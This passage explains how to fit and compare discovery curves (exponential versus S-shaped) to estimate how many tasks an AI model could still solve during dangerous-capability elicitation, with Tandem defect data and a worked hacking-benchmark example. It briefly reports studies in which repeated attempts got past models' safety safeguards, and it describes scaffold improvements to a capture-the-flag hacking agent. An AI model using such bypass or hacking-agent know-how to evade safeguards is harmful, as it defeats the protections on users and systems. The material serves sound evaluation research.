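An evaluator can take starting odds from past records and update them with her own log. After cleaning the log and choosing a measure of effort, she can test the log for a trend and check that each curve has a finite best fit. She can then fit both curves, compare them, and see how well each predicts a held-out part of the log. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* also puts the trend test before fitting, because the curves may give unreasonable results on data that show no slowdown.

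### Testing for a trend

The Laplace factor compares the average position of the discoveries with the midpoint of the effort. If testers made n discoveries in total effort T, and the average discovery came at effort t̄, then

U = √(12n) × (t̄/T − 1/2)

If the pace were constant, each discovery would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the record, and U would roughly follow a standard normal distribution, falling outside the range −2 to 2 only about one time in twenty. A negative U means that discoveries came mostly in the first half of the effort, so the pace has slowed, while a positive U means that the pace has risen. If the evaluator stopped at the moment of a discovery, she should leave that discovery out of the calculation.

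For K periods of equal effort, with nᵢ discoveries in period i and n in all, the formula becomes

U = [Σ (i − 1)nᵢ − n(K − 1)/2] / √(n(K² − 1)/12)

In the six-day log, the daily counts were 3, 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3. With days numbered from 0, the day numbers of all the discoveries add up to 52. A constant pace would give 52.5 on average, so U is −0.06 and the log shows no trend.

The factor detects a slowdown or a speed-up, but it does not identify the curve's shape. The table gives the factor's approximate value at three points on the two curves drawn through the six-day log in the first section, assuming discoveries followed each curve exactly.

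| Effort so far | Concave curve (total 60) | S-shaped curve (total 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| 6 days | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 12 days | −1.4 | −2.3 |

By day twelve, U is more negative for the S-shaped curve because that curve is closer to its ceiling. A strongly negative U at the end is therefore not evidence for a concave curve. Recalculating U as the log grows is more informative, because U tends to stay below zero throughout for a concave curve and to start positive and then turn negative for an S-shaped one.

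Huang and colleagues calculated the factor this way for two software records. It was negative throughout for Tandem's Release 1. For Ohba's database application, it stayed between −2 and 2 for about the first 75% of the time and then turned negative. This suggests a late slowdown, but the earlier values are too small to establish that the pace rose first.

The choice of effort measure can change the result. After 14 weeks of testing on Tandem's Release 4, Wood's figures give a factor of −0.04 by calendar week and about −2.1 by hours of execution time. Wood rescaled the defect counts, which affects the size of the factor but not its sign. Wood could not get any estimate from calendar time until week 15, which is consistent with the near-zero value by week.

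### Checking that a best fit exists

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed record most probable. For discoveries at efforts t₁ to tₙ that follow the Poisson assumption, the log-likelihood is

ln L = Σ ln m′(tᵢ) − m(T)

The first term rewards a curve that is steep where discoveries occurred, and the second penalises it for predicting too many. For the exponential model this becomes

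ln L = n ln a + n ln b − bnt̄ − a(1 − e^(−bT))

The individual times have disappeared, so the fit depends only on the number of discoveries, their average position and the total effort. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = n/(1 − e^(−bT)), so the fitted curve passes through the final count. Substituting this into the derivative with respect to b, and writing x for bT, gives

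t̄/T = 1/x − 1/(e^x − 1)

As x grows from zero, the right side falls steadily from 1/2 towards 0, so the equation has exactly one positive solution if the average position is below 1/2 and none otherwise. If it has none, the likelihood keeps rising as the total grows and the curve straightens into a line. The estimate of the total is therefore finite only when the Laplace factor is negative.

The same steps for the delayed S-shaped model give

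ln L = n ln a + 2n ln b + Σ ln tᵢ − bnt̄ − a(1 − (1 + bT)e^(−bT))

t̄/T = 2/x − x/(e^x − 1 − x)

The sum of the logarithms contains neither a nor b, so it doesn't affect the fitted parameters. This time the right side starts at 2/3, so the model has a finite total only if the average position is below 2/3. The limits for the exponential and delayed models, 1/2 and 2/3, are their average positions when the total is infinite. The exponential model's pace is then constant, while the delayed model's pace rises in proportion to effort.

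If the average lies between 1/2 and 2/3, only the delayed model gives a finite total. This doesn't show that the delayed model is right, because a steady search with no sign of a ceiling also produces an average in that range about half the time. The evaluator should report that her log puts no upper limit on the total under the exponential model.

A finite total can still be nearly useless as an estimate. The exponential total is 1.4 times the number found when the average position is 0.40, 2.2 times when it is 0.45, and 8.8 times when it is 0.49. In the six-day log, the average position is 0.496, and the fitted total is about 440 tasks on a suite of 80. If one task solved on day five had been solved on day six instead, the fitted total would have been infinite.

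*Solving ML equations for 2-parameter Poisson-process models for ungrouped software-failure data* (Knafl and Morgan, 1996) gives existence conditions for several models of this kind and reduces each fit to one equation in one unknown. It also bounds the solution, so a simple search can find it. *Solving maximum likelihood equations for two-parameter software reliability models using grouped data* (Knafl, 1992) does the same for counts per period. With grouped data, placing each discovery at the midpoint of its period gives the existence condition exactly for the exponential model and approximately for the delayed S-shaped model.

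Software researchers learned to make this check after getting strange results. *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability* (1981) examined the Jelinski and Moranda model, which has the same expected curve as the exponential, and found that a major cause of its nonsensical estimates was data in which reliability was getting worse. If a program reports a total of several thousand without a warning, the same problem may be the cause.

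### Fitting both curves

For daily or weekly counts, the evaluator maximises

ln L = Σ nᵢ ln[m(tᵢ) − m(tᵢ₋₁)] − m(T)

where tᵢ is now the effort at the end of period i. The calculation uses only new discoveries in each period, which are independent of one another under the Poisson assumption.

Least squares, the usual alternative, minimises the sum of squared gaps between the running count and the curve m(t). Wood preferred it for single estimates because a spreadsheet can fit any formula with it, and because its estimated totals were slightly steadier and closer to later experience.

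The usual intervals for a curve fitted to the running count are much too narrow because they treat the points as independent. In fact, one lucky morning raises every later count. On the concave curve for the six-day log, the counts at the end of days five and six have a correlation of 0.93, so the sixth point adds little new information. The smoothness of the running count also makes the scatter seem smaller than it is.

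The same problem occurs in epidemiology. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of measurement noise and fitted a model to either weekly cases or their running total. Both methods estimated the rate of spread with little bias, but fitting to running totals produced 99% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The exact figure would differ for discovery curves, though the cause is the same. King and colleagues recommend never fitting models to cumulative data.

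Wood's results for Release 4 show a similar contrast. At the end of testing, least squares gave a nearly correct total of 52, with a 90% interval of 48 to 56. Maximum likelihood gave a worse total, 62, with an interval of 51 to 106. But the least-squares intervals for weeks 12 to 14 were all below 52, the total that the same method gave by week 19. Wood considered the likelihood intervals the most credible, although none of them seemed satisfactory.

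A third method fits the logarithm of the weekly discovery rate. It is best avoided because it can't handle a week with no discoveries, and in week 18 it gave an interval from −3,196 to 3,846 defects.

An evaluator can get a better interval from the likelihood. She tries a range of totals, refits b for each, and keeps every total whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This gives an approximate 95% interval, which can be lopsided and have no upper limit. For the six-day log, the exponential interval runs from about 22 tasks to infinity. The delayed S-shaped interval runs from the 21 tasks already found to slightly more than the 80 in the suite.

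More effort does not remove all the uncertainty. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the exponential model's estimates do not converge on the true parameters even if testing continues forever. The search yields only a finite number of discoveries, so the evidence about a and b stops accumulating. An evaluator cares more about how many tasks in her own suite can be solved. An exhaustive search would eventually reveal that number, but she will usually have to stop well before then.

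### Comparing the fits

The exponential and delayed S-shaped models are not special cases of each other, so she can compare them with the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, and a lower AIC is better. Both models have two parameters, so the penalties cancel and the difference in AIC is twice the difference in log-likelihood. A gap of 2 means the record is e (about 2.7) times as probable under the better fit. Both fits must use the same data, so if she treats the first run as a baseline for the delayed model, she has to leave it out of the exponential fit too.

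The sum of logarithms in the delayed model's likelihood now matters, because the exponential likelihood has no corresponding term. A very early discovery has a large negative logarithm, which greatly lowers the delayed model's likelihood. The first few discoveries can therefore determine which model is chosen, even though the estimated totals depend on the average position of the discoveries.

Weeks 1 to 13 of Tandem's Release 1 show how strong this effect can be. If we fit both models to Wood's weekly counts by maximum likelihood, the exponential model's AIC is lower by about 33. The whole difference comes from the first week, when testers found 16 defects. The exponential model predicts 9.5 for that week and the delayed model 3.1. In elicitation, a batch of easy tasks solved by the first plain prompt would have the same effect, even if the engineer then went through a long learning phase.

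A likelihood-ratio test is available when one model is a special case of the other. In the Weibull and gamma families, a shape of 1 gives the exponential. The evaluator fits the curve once with the shape fixed at 1 and once with it free, and calculates

2 × (ln L with the shape free − ln L with the shape fixed)

If the exponential is right, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, a standard result that *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* also uses. A value above 3.84 rejects the exponential at the 5% level. A fitted shape above 1 favours an S-shaped curve, and one below 1 favours a concave curve with a long tail. In the gamma family, fixing the shape at 2 tests the delayed S-shaped model in the same way.

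For the six-day log, the fits are as follows. Log-likelihoods and AICs are relative to the exponential.

| Model | Estimated total | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 440 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 28 | −0.24 | +0.5 |
| Weibull, shape 1.25 | 40 | +0.09 | +1.8 |

The likelihood-ratio statistic for the Weibull shape is about 0.2, far below the 3.84 threshold. An evaluator who reported only the model with the lowest AIC would choose a total more than five times the size of the suite because of an AIC difference of 0.5. The concave curve from earlier sections, with a total of 60, fits this log almost as well as the one with a total of 440.

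Ohba's inflection model needs a lower threshold. Its parameter β comes from the share of tasks within reach at the start, so it can't be negative, and the model becomes the exponential when β is 0, the lowest value allowed. If the exponential is right, random variation will pull the best estimate below 0 in about half of all records. The fitting program then stops at 0, and the statistic is exactly 0. The 5% threshold therefore falls from 3.84 to about 2.71, and an evaluator who uses 3.84 will miss some real departures from the exponential.

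Rejecting β = 0 doesn't establish an S shape, because the curve remains concave until β exceeds 1. The test for an inflection point compares the free fit with one in which β is fixed at 1. That value is inside the permitted range, so the ordinary threshold applies.

These thresholds assume that discoveries are independent. If they usually arrive in batches of three, because one repair unlocks several tasks, 21 discoveries hold roughly as much information as seven independent ones. Dividing the likelihood-ratio statistic by three gives a rough correction. The chi-square approximation is also unreliable when the sample is small or the exponential curve's fitted total approaches infinity. To check the approximation, the evaluator can simulate a thousand logs from each fitted curve, refit both models to every log, and count how often the comparison picks the curve that produced the data.

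AIC values from other studies may not be comparable with hers. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* found no significant difference in AIC among nine models across its 88 projects. But AIC varied so much between projects that the test would probably have missed a consistent difference within them. The delayed S-shaped model had a lower average AIC than the exponential (3,767 against 3,896), although its average R² was worse. The study fitted the curves to running counts by least squares, so its AIC values depend on the same false assumption of independent points.

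### Predicting a hidden stretch

A good score on the data used for fitting may not carry over to later discoveries. The evaluator can test this by hiding the last quarter or third of her effort, refitting both curves to the rest, and predicting the hidden part. Huang and colleagues repeat this from many cut-off points and plot the relative error

(predicted count − actual count) / actual count

Positive values mean that the model predicted too many discoveries. Using several cut-off points matters because one unusual day can decide a single comparison.

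Forecasts are usually scored on the running count, which makes them look better than they are because it includes everything found before the cut-off. On Release 1, the exponential fitted to weeks 1 to 13 predicted 105 defects by week 20, and the delayed S-shaped model predicted 96. Testers had found 100, so both forecasts were within 5% and would pass the 10% standard that Ullah and colleagues used. But only ten of those defects were found after week 13. The exponential predicted 15 and the delayed model 6, errors of 50% and 40%.

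The delayed model forecast the hidden stretch slightly better, but its estimate of the total was much further off. It estimated 99, which testers had already passed by the end of testing, while the exponential model estimated about 143. One year after release, the known total was 134. The hidden stretch covered too little of the remaining search to show which model estimated the total better.

In the six-day log, hiding days five and six leaves 14 discoveries with an average position of exactly 1/2. The exponential therefore becomes a straight line with no finite total, and it predicts seven more discoveries in the hidden days. The delayed model predicts 3.2 more and an eventual total of 19. The engineer found exactly seven more, which brought her to 21 solved tasks. If the delayed fit were exactly right, seven or more would turn up only about 4% of the time, though the real chance is higher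 because the fit rests on so few discoveries. This result counts somewhat against the delayed curve, but the straight line, which predicted better here, gives no estimate of how many discoveries remain.

### Watching whether the total settles

An evaluator should also refit the curves as new data arrive and check how much the estimated total changes. Wood's rule of thumb is that the estimate should change by no more than about 10% from one week to the next, and its interval should be narrowing. In Wood's experience and in earlier software work, estimates usually became this stable only after about 60% of the testing period. Discoveries first have to slow somewhat in the data, because the estimated total depends on how quickly the discovery rate falls.

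Release 3 took longer to meet the rule. From week 8 to week 12, the totals estimated from its exponential fit were 163, 107, 93, 87 and 84. The weekly changes were 34%, 13%, 6% and 3%, so the estimate met the rule only in the last two weeks of a 12-week test.

The 60% figure is difficult to apply to elicitation because it is a percentage of the length of a completed test. Tandem planned its testing around a release, and Wood could see afterwards when 60% of the testing period had passed. An evaluator's end date may depend on when the developer grants access or when a report is due. Sixty per cent of a two-week evaluation is just over eight days, but nobody knows whether that covers most of the possible search or a small part of it.

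The share of discoveries already made probably matters more. About 60% of the way through the testing weeks, testers had found 64% of the defects eventually known for Release 1, 59% for Release 3 and 63% for Release 4. An evaluator can't calculate this share directly, because it depends on the total she is trying to estimate.

Weekly checks are also too infrequent for a two-week project. She could refit after each tenth of the planned effort instead, but each refit would then add only a few discoveries, so a change below 10% might just mean that little new information had arrived. It is therefore safer to record how many discoveries and hours each refit added, and to treat a steady total as meaningful only if it stays steady after substantial new work.

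A steady estimate can still be wrong, because a model with the wrong shape can give just as steady an estimate as one with the right shape. On Release 1, Wood's delayed S-shaped estimate of total defects rose only from 99 to 102 between weeks 17 and 20, and stayed far below the 134 defects eventually known.

### Why small counts seldom settle the shape

Kim and colleagues point out that sparse or noisy data make parameter estimates unstable. Such data also make comparisons between shapes unstable, and the evaluator can estimate how many discoveries she would need to tell the shapes apart. Suppose the true curve for the six-day log is the S-shaped one with a total of 30. It predicts about 21 discoveries by day six. The closest exponential is a straight line, and each discovery with an exact time adds on average only 0.048 to the difference in log-likelihood. All 21 add about 1.0, or odds of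 2.7 to one.

Odds of 20 to one would require about 60 discoveries spread over the same part of the curve, but this search can never produce more than 30. If the log has only daily totals, the average evidence per discovery falls to 0.034, and almost 90 discoveries would be needed. Exact times help in a short project, but continuing past day six would help more, because the S-shaped curve would start to flatten while a straight line would not.

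Even a close fit to a long log is weak evidence that a curve's predicted total is right, because curves that agree over the data can diverge beyond it. Earlier software records are of limited help in checking these totals because, as Kim and colleagues note, it is often hard to tell how many defects remained when data collection ended.

When the tests disagree or their differences are small, the evaluator should report the totals and intervals from both shapes. If reruns and failed transcripts show a learning phase, she can give the S-shaped result more weight. An AIC difference below about 2 should hardly change her initial odds.

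## How the wrong shape distorts the estimate of what remains

Choosing the wrong curve can make the estimated number of undiscovered tasks too high or too low. The direction of the error depends on the true shape, on how far the search has progressed, and on whether the evaluator fits a curve or reasons from the shape she expects.

### Before the inflection point

Suppose discoveries follow a delayed S-shaped curve with a total of 100 tasks and b = 0.5 per week, so the inflection point comes at the end of week two. On average, testers have solved 9 tasks by the end of week one, 26 by week two, 44 by week three and 59 by week four.

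An evaluator who assumes the curve is concave expects never to find tasks faster than she did in the first week. If she found 9 tasks that week, she expects at most 36 by the end of week four. The true figure of 59 is almost two thirds higher.

This mistake could end the evaluation. Suppose she thinks a week of work is worthwhile only if it brings at least ten new tasks. She found nine in the first week and expects fewer from now on, so she stops with 91 tasks undiscovered. If she had known the true curve, she would have continued, because weeks two to five bring about 17, 18, 15 and 12 discoveries, and she would have stopped after week five with 71 tasks discovered.

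A maximum-likelihood fit of the exponential errs in the opposite direction, overestimating the total. The fitted total is infinite when the average discovery falls at or past the halfway point of the effort so far, and at the end of week four it falls 54% of the way through. The fit gives no finite total until about week 5.4, when testers have already found 75 of the 100 tasks.

| End of week | Found | Actually remaining | Remaining according to the exponential fit |
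|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59 | 41 | No finite number |
| 6 | 80 | 20 | 298 |
| 8 | 91 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 96 | 4 | 22 |
| 12 | 98 | 2 | 10 |

The estimate falls quickly once the slowdown appears in the data, but at week twelve it is still nearly six times too high.

### Fitting an S-shaped curve to concave data

The delayed S-shaped model underestimates how many tasks remain when the true curve is exponential. If the true total is again 100 and testers have found 39 tasks, a maximum-likelihood fit of the delayed model estimates that 7 remain, when the true number is 61. After testers have found 63, the estimate is 6 instead of 37, and after they have found 86, it is 2.5 instead of 13.5.

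The error arises because the delayed curve's pace must peak. If the actual pace is steady, the best fit puts the peak inside the record and a decline after it. The fitted total then always implies that testers have found 75% of what there is to find, whether they have worked for a day or a year. This is why the delayed fit to the six-day log gave a total of 28 for 21 solved tasks, even though the log showed no slowdown.

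The same record can therefore support very different totals. For 100 discoveries, the two maximum-likelihood fits give:

| Average position of the discoveries, as a share of total effort | Remaining, exponential | Remaining, delayed S-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.42 | 61 | 10 |
| 0.48 | 368 | 25 |
| 0.54 | No finite number | 63 |

Whenever the exponential model gives a finite total, its estimate of the number of remaining tasks is at least five times the delayed model's. The ratio is smallest when the average position is around 0.36, and it grows without limit as the position approaches one half.

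Chance adds to the error. With 100 discoveries, the average position has a standard error of about 0.03, so the step from 0.42 to 0.48 is only about two standard errors. That step multiplies the exponential curve's estimate of the remainder by six and the delayed curve's estimate by 2.5.

### Seven models on one Tandem release

Real data can show which estimates were close if someone kept counting defects after testing ended. Testers found 100 defects in Tandem's Release 1, and another 34 were found in the first year after release. Wood fitted several models to the test data by least squares as testing went on.

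| Model | Shape | Total predicted at week 10 | At week 14 | At week 20 | Remaining at week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | S-shaped | 71 | 91 | 102 | 2 |
| Yamada Rayleigh | S-shaped | 77 | 98 | 111 | 11 |
| Gompertz | S-shaped | 96 | 107 | 112 | 12 |
| Exponential | Concave | 98 | 129 | 133 | 33 |
| Logarithmic Poisson | Concave | 140 | 161 | 160 | 60 |
| Yamada exponential | Concave | 152 | 204 | 213 | 113 |
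| Pareto | Concave | 757 | 735 | 462 | 362 |
| *Actual figures* | | *75 found* | *93 found* | *100 found* | *34 found in the first year* |

The two Yamada models are meant to account for changes in testing effort. The Pareto model assumes that defects cause failures at different rates and that testers remove the most active ones first.

All three S-shaped models underestimated the total number of defects. Wood expected this, because the record looked concave from the start. According to the delayed model, testers had found 98% of the defects by the end of testing, but they had actually found at most 75%.

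Some of the delayed model's estimates were also clearly too low when they were made. At week 10 it estimated a total of 71 defects, although testers had already found 75, and its totals at weeks 12 and 14 were also below the running count. Least squares allows this because it doesn't force the curve through the latest count. Maximum likelihood never gives a total below the count, so an evaluator who uses it won't see this warning sign, even though the estimate may still be wrong. For Wood's weekly figures, the delayed S-shaped model fitted by maximum likelihood gives a total of about 104, which leaves 4 defects instead of 34.

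The exponential model's final estimate was off by only one defect, but that accuracy depended partly on the fitting method and the date. Fitted by maximum likelihood, the model estimated a total of 150 defects at week 16 but only 122 at week 20, after two weeks with no new defects. The week-20 total implies that 22 defects remained, about a third too few. The exponential was the best model on this record, but it was badly wrong halfway through the test. At week 10, its least-squares fit predicted 23 more defects when 59 were still to come.

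The logarithmic model has no finite total, so Wood improvised one. He worked out when 90% of the remaining defects would have been found according to the exponential model, then used the logarithmic model's predicted count at that time. He suspected that the logarithmic model did fairly well because its cut-off came from the exponential model. An evaluator who needs a total from a logarithmic curve would also have to choose a cut-off, and the total would depend on that choice.

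The Weibull model and a variant of Ohba's formula gave exactly the same results as the exponential. Both can take other shapes, but none fitted these data better. Estimating the shape from the data would have avoided the delayed model's error here, though a shorter record might not have constrained the shape so well.

The Pareto total of 462 is harder to judge because a one-year count would miss any defects that rarely cause failures and stay hidden for years. However, Wood expected few additions because on some releases the defects found after the first year had roughly balanced the open reports that turned out to be duplicates or not defects.

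*Selecting software reliability growth models and improving their predictive accuracy* compared common models on large projects from Ericsson, Volvo Cars and Saab, and found that the logistic and Gompertz models, both S-shaped, were the most accurate. At Tandem, however, the Gompertz model estimated that only 12 defects remained when there were at least 34. Tandem's result therefore shows that fitting an S-shaped curve to a concave record can underestimate what remains, but it doesn't show that most records are concave.

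In the same comparison, predictions improved when analysts used the growth rate from earlier projects. An evaluator could try this by using logs from previous models to fix b in advance. She would then only have to estimate the total from the new log, which would help most when the new curve had not yet started to flatten. However, the fixed rate could reflect conditions that no longer apply to the new model, such as a learning phase that the team no longer needs.

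### What each error costs

An evaluator who wrongly chooses an S-shaped curve will probably report that the search is nearly finished, and so understate what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most AI risk evaluations already lean towards underestimating worst-case risks, sometimes with significant consequences. Wrongly choosing an S-shaped curve would add to that underestimate.

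Stopping early hides more capability on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues measured this for the AI's computation, though not for testers' work. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added nearly 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Wrongly declaring the search finished would have missed little improvement on the software tasks and much more on the mathematics problems.

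Wrongly choosing a concave curve wastes engineers' time and can raise a false alarm. At week eight of the first example, the evaluator would report 54 undiscovered tasks when there were 9. A developer might respond by delaying a release or adding safeguards that hinder legitimate users. Developers may also stop listening to evaluators who repeatedly predict large hidden capabilities that never appear.

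The two errors also differ in how easily an evaluator can notice them. If she overestimates what remains, she is likely to keep working, and the new data bring the estimate down. In the first example, the exponential estimate fell from 298 to 54 in two weeks. If she underestimates what remains, she is likely to stop, so her log will never show the mistake, and somebody else may discover a capability she missed after release.

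European rules favour avoiding the second error. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. But the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code also calls for scrutiny proportionate to the risk, and a precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. The code therefore gives an evaluator reason to keep looking when the shape is uncertain, but only in proportion to the risk.

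Software researchers put such trade-offs into a cost formula. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, write the cost of releasing a program at time t as

c(t) = c₁m(t) + c₂(m(T) − m(t)) + c₃t

where c₁ is the cost of fixing a fault found in testing, c₂ is the higher cost of fixing one found after release, c₃ is the cost of testing per unit of time, and T is the end of the program's life. In elicitation, c₂ would be the harm from a capability that nobody prepared for. Another hour of testing pays for itself as long as the pace of discovery is above c₃/(c₂ − c₁). The exponential pace only falls, so there is one best time to stop:

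t* = (1/b) ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

On an S-shaped curve, the pace of discovery can cross the threshold twice, first while rising and then while falling. The first crossing is the worst time to stop because the most productive work is just beginning. The evaluator who gave up after finding nine tasks in week one made this mistake.

Nagaraju and Fiondella tested the exponential rule on a record of 397 faults. They set the costs at $100 for a fault found in testing, $15,000 for one found later, and $20 per unit of testing time. At those costs, testing stops paying for itself when it finds fewer than one fault per 745 units. They refitted the curve every 500 units, and the rule first recommended release at 30,500 units. Stopping there would have cost $2.32 million, about 21% more than the best possible decision. Waiting until 51,000 units would have reduced the excess to about 0.3%. They assumed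 the program contained only the 397 faults in the record, so the true cost of stopping early could have been higher.

This example also shows that fitting a concave curve can lead an evaluator to stop a search too soon. Waiting until the recommendation held over many refits helped, and an evaluator could do the same, but the number of refits that worked on this record may not suit another.

The stopping rule uses the pace of discovery, for which the two shapes often give similar short-run predictions. For the six-day log, the concave curve with a total of 60 predicts 11.6 discoveries in the next five days, and the S-shaped curve with a total of 30 predicts 7.3. If seven discoveries would make five more days worthwhile, the engineer should continue under either curve. If it would take twelve, she should stop under either. The choice of shape affects her decision only when the number required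 falls between the two predictions, but she would report 39 tasks remaining under the concave curve and 9 under the S-shaped one.

### Whether assuming a concave curve is safe

Missing a capability can do more harm than wasting a few days, so an evaluator might assume a concave curve whenever she is unsure. After the inflection point, this usually makes her more cautious, because the exponential predicts several times as many remaining tasks as the delayed model. Before the inflection point, fitting an exponential gives her no upper limit on the number of remaining tasks, and so a reason to continue. But if she instead assumes that a slow first week is the fastest she can expect, she may stop searching just before discoveries speed up.

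The rule also doesn't specify which concave curve to use. On Release 1, the concave models' final totals ranged from 133 (the exponential) to 462. Because the exponential's totals tend to be too low, Malaiya advises in his course slides treating the testing time calculated from it as a lower estimate.

Unequal task difficulty makes this problem worse. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, where success on a harmful request meant getting past the AI's safeguards. For each problem or request, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. Averaged over the whole set, the shortfall from complete success usually shrank much more slowly, following a power law, because a few items had tiny chances of success.

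Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers got past its safeguards on every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no long tail of hard requests, and the attackers' failures fell faster than a power law. An evaluator therefore can't assume there will always be a long tail.

The choice of curve changes how many more attempts to plan for. Under an exponential curve, halving the unsolved share always takes the same number of extra attempts. Under a power law, in which the unsolved share after n attempts falls as n^(−α), *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that each halving multiplies the attempts needed by 2^(1/α). If α is 0.5, a suite that is 20% unsolved after 100 attempts per task will need 400 attempts per task to reach 10% and 1,600 to reach 5%.

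As in the earlier three-task example, an exponential fitted to the early attempts would miss this tail. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) constructs two kinds of suite that are hard to tell apart at first, both with an average solve chance of 10% per attempt. In one, the chance varies smoothly across tasks, and no task is impossible. In the other, about 53% of the tasks have a 19% chance per attempt and the rest can never be solved.

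The table applies these two cases to suites of 100 tasks. The exponential curve passes through the expected counts after 5 and 10 attempts.

| | Chances vary smoothly | 19% or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Solved after 5 attempts per task | 35 | 34 |
| Solved after 10 attempts per task | 52 | 46 |
| Total according to the exponential | 66 | 53 |
| True total | 100 | 53 |

The exponential is exactly right for the second suite, because all its solvable tasks are equally hard. For the first suite, it gives an estimate of 14 remaining tasks when there are actually 48. The evaluator missed most of the remaining tasks even though she was right that the curve was concave.

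Schaeffer and colleagues offer a better way to forecast returns from repeated attempts. They estimate how the chance of success is spread across tasks, including those the AI has not yet solved, and calculate the curve from that spread. In tests on simulated data, the method's estimates of how fast failures would decrease had about a tenth of the relative error of estimates from fitting the curve directly. The method still requires an assumption about the hardest tasks, which evaluators know least about.

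She can also report a lower bound instead of a single estimate. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for species, argues that a good lower bound is often more practical than an imprecise total when much remains undiscovered. Anne Chao's estimator from ecology provides one. If the AI attempts every task k times, solving Q₁ tasks exactly once and Q₂ exactly twice, the number of solvable tasks still unsolved is at least about

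((k − 1)/k) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

After ten attempts, the expected counts give a bound of 22 for the first suite, which is well below the true 48 but closer than the exponential's 14. For the second suite, they give 6, which is correct. An evaluator who has been changing her scaffold should apply the formula only to repeated, independent runs of the finished version. The bound then covers only what that scaffold could still find, and a better one might find more.

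## A worked choice: four weeks of agent design on a hacking benchmark

The procedure needs a dated log of elicitation work, and few evaluators have published one. One exception is *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), in which a small team at Palisade Research describes improving an AI agent on InterCode-CTF and reports its score after each week of work. InterCode-CTF is a suite of 100 hacking tasks from a practice site for high-school students.

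Fifteen tasks were left out: 12 needed Internet resources that were no longer available, two needed a model that could read images, and one had an answer that no longer matched its website. The baseline agent solved 40 of the other 85. The score then rose to 52, 65, 76 and 81 over four weeks.

The record is now out of date. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), AISI reported in February 2026 that the best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges in a test that drew on public sets for school and university students. But the record still illustrates the choice between curve shapes on real elicitation data. Turtayev and colleagues did not fit curves to their counts, so the trend tests, fits and forecasts below are new calculations.

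### What the team changed

The baseline agent had ten actions per task and one attempt. It could see only its last five actions and the first 500 characters of each result. In its logs, the team found several faults that METR would call spurious. The agent often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it, and it tried to use programs that weren't installed. The team gave it more turns, its full history, the missing programs, and an output format that stopped it from writing malformed commands.

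They then tried different ways of organising the agent's work. In Plan&Solve, the model writes a plan before acting. In ReAct, it writes a thought before each action. ReAct&Plan adds a planning step to ReAct. o1-preview writes the plan, and GPT-4o, an older and cheaper model, does the rest. Tree of Thoughts tries five candidate actions at each step and continues from the two most promising.

| Agent design | Solved with one attempt | Solved with several attempts |
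|---|---|---|
| Baseline with o1-preview | 49 | Not run |
| Plan&Solve | 56 | Not run |
| Tree of Thoughts | 62 | Not run |
| ReAct | 71 | 76 (five attempts) |
| ReAct&Plan | 76 | 81 (five attempts) |

The score of 76 in week three matches two of these setups, so the weekly scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from better design and how much from extra attempts. With ten attempts instead of one, the unchanged baseline agent using GPT-4 went from 40 tasks to 53, about as large a gain as in the whole first week.

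The models changed too. The starting score of 40 is GPT-4's, but the final agent mostly used GPT-4o, which solved only 26 tasks with the baseline design. A version of the final agent that used only GPT-4o solved 79, so elicitation added 53 tasks for that model. Ten attempts with the baseline design would have added 17 of those 53.

The team also ran ablations, removing or weakening one part of the finished agent at a time to see how much the score fell.

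| Change to the finished agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| No added software packages | 78 |
| 10 turns per task instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original command parsing instead of structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

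Undoing any single repair to the setup reduced the number of solved tasks by at most eight, so there is no sign that one large blocker held back most of the suite. The ablations could miss such a blocker, though, because other parts of a finished agent may compensate for the missing part when they could not have in week one. Differences of two or three tasks may also be chance, since Turtayev and colleagues found that an agent could solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with identical settings.

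### Getting the record ready

Palisade's weekly figures appear to be scores of the current agent, not a running count of first solves. Reporting scores makes sense for measuring capability, and METR (2024) advises evaluators to use the highest-performing version of a scaffold. But a new version can fail tasks that an earlier one solved, even as it solves new ones. The score rose by five in the last week, but Turtayev and colleagues name only three tasks that the added planning solved and earlier agents had failed. The true discovery curve may therefore have been flatter at the end than the curve of weekly scores.

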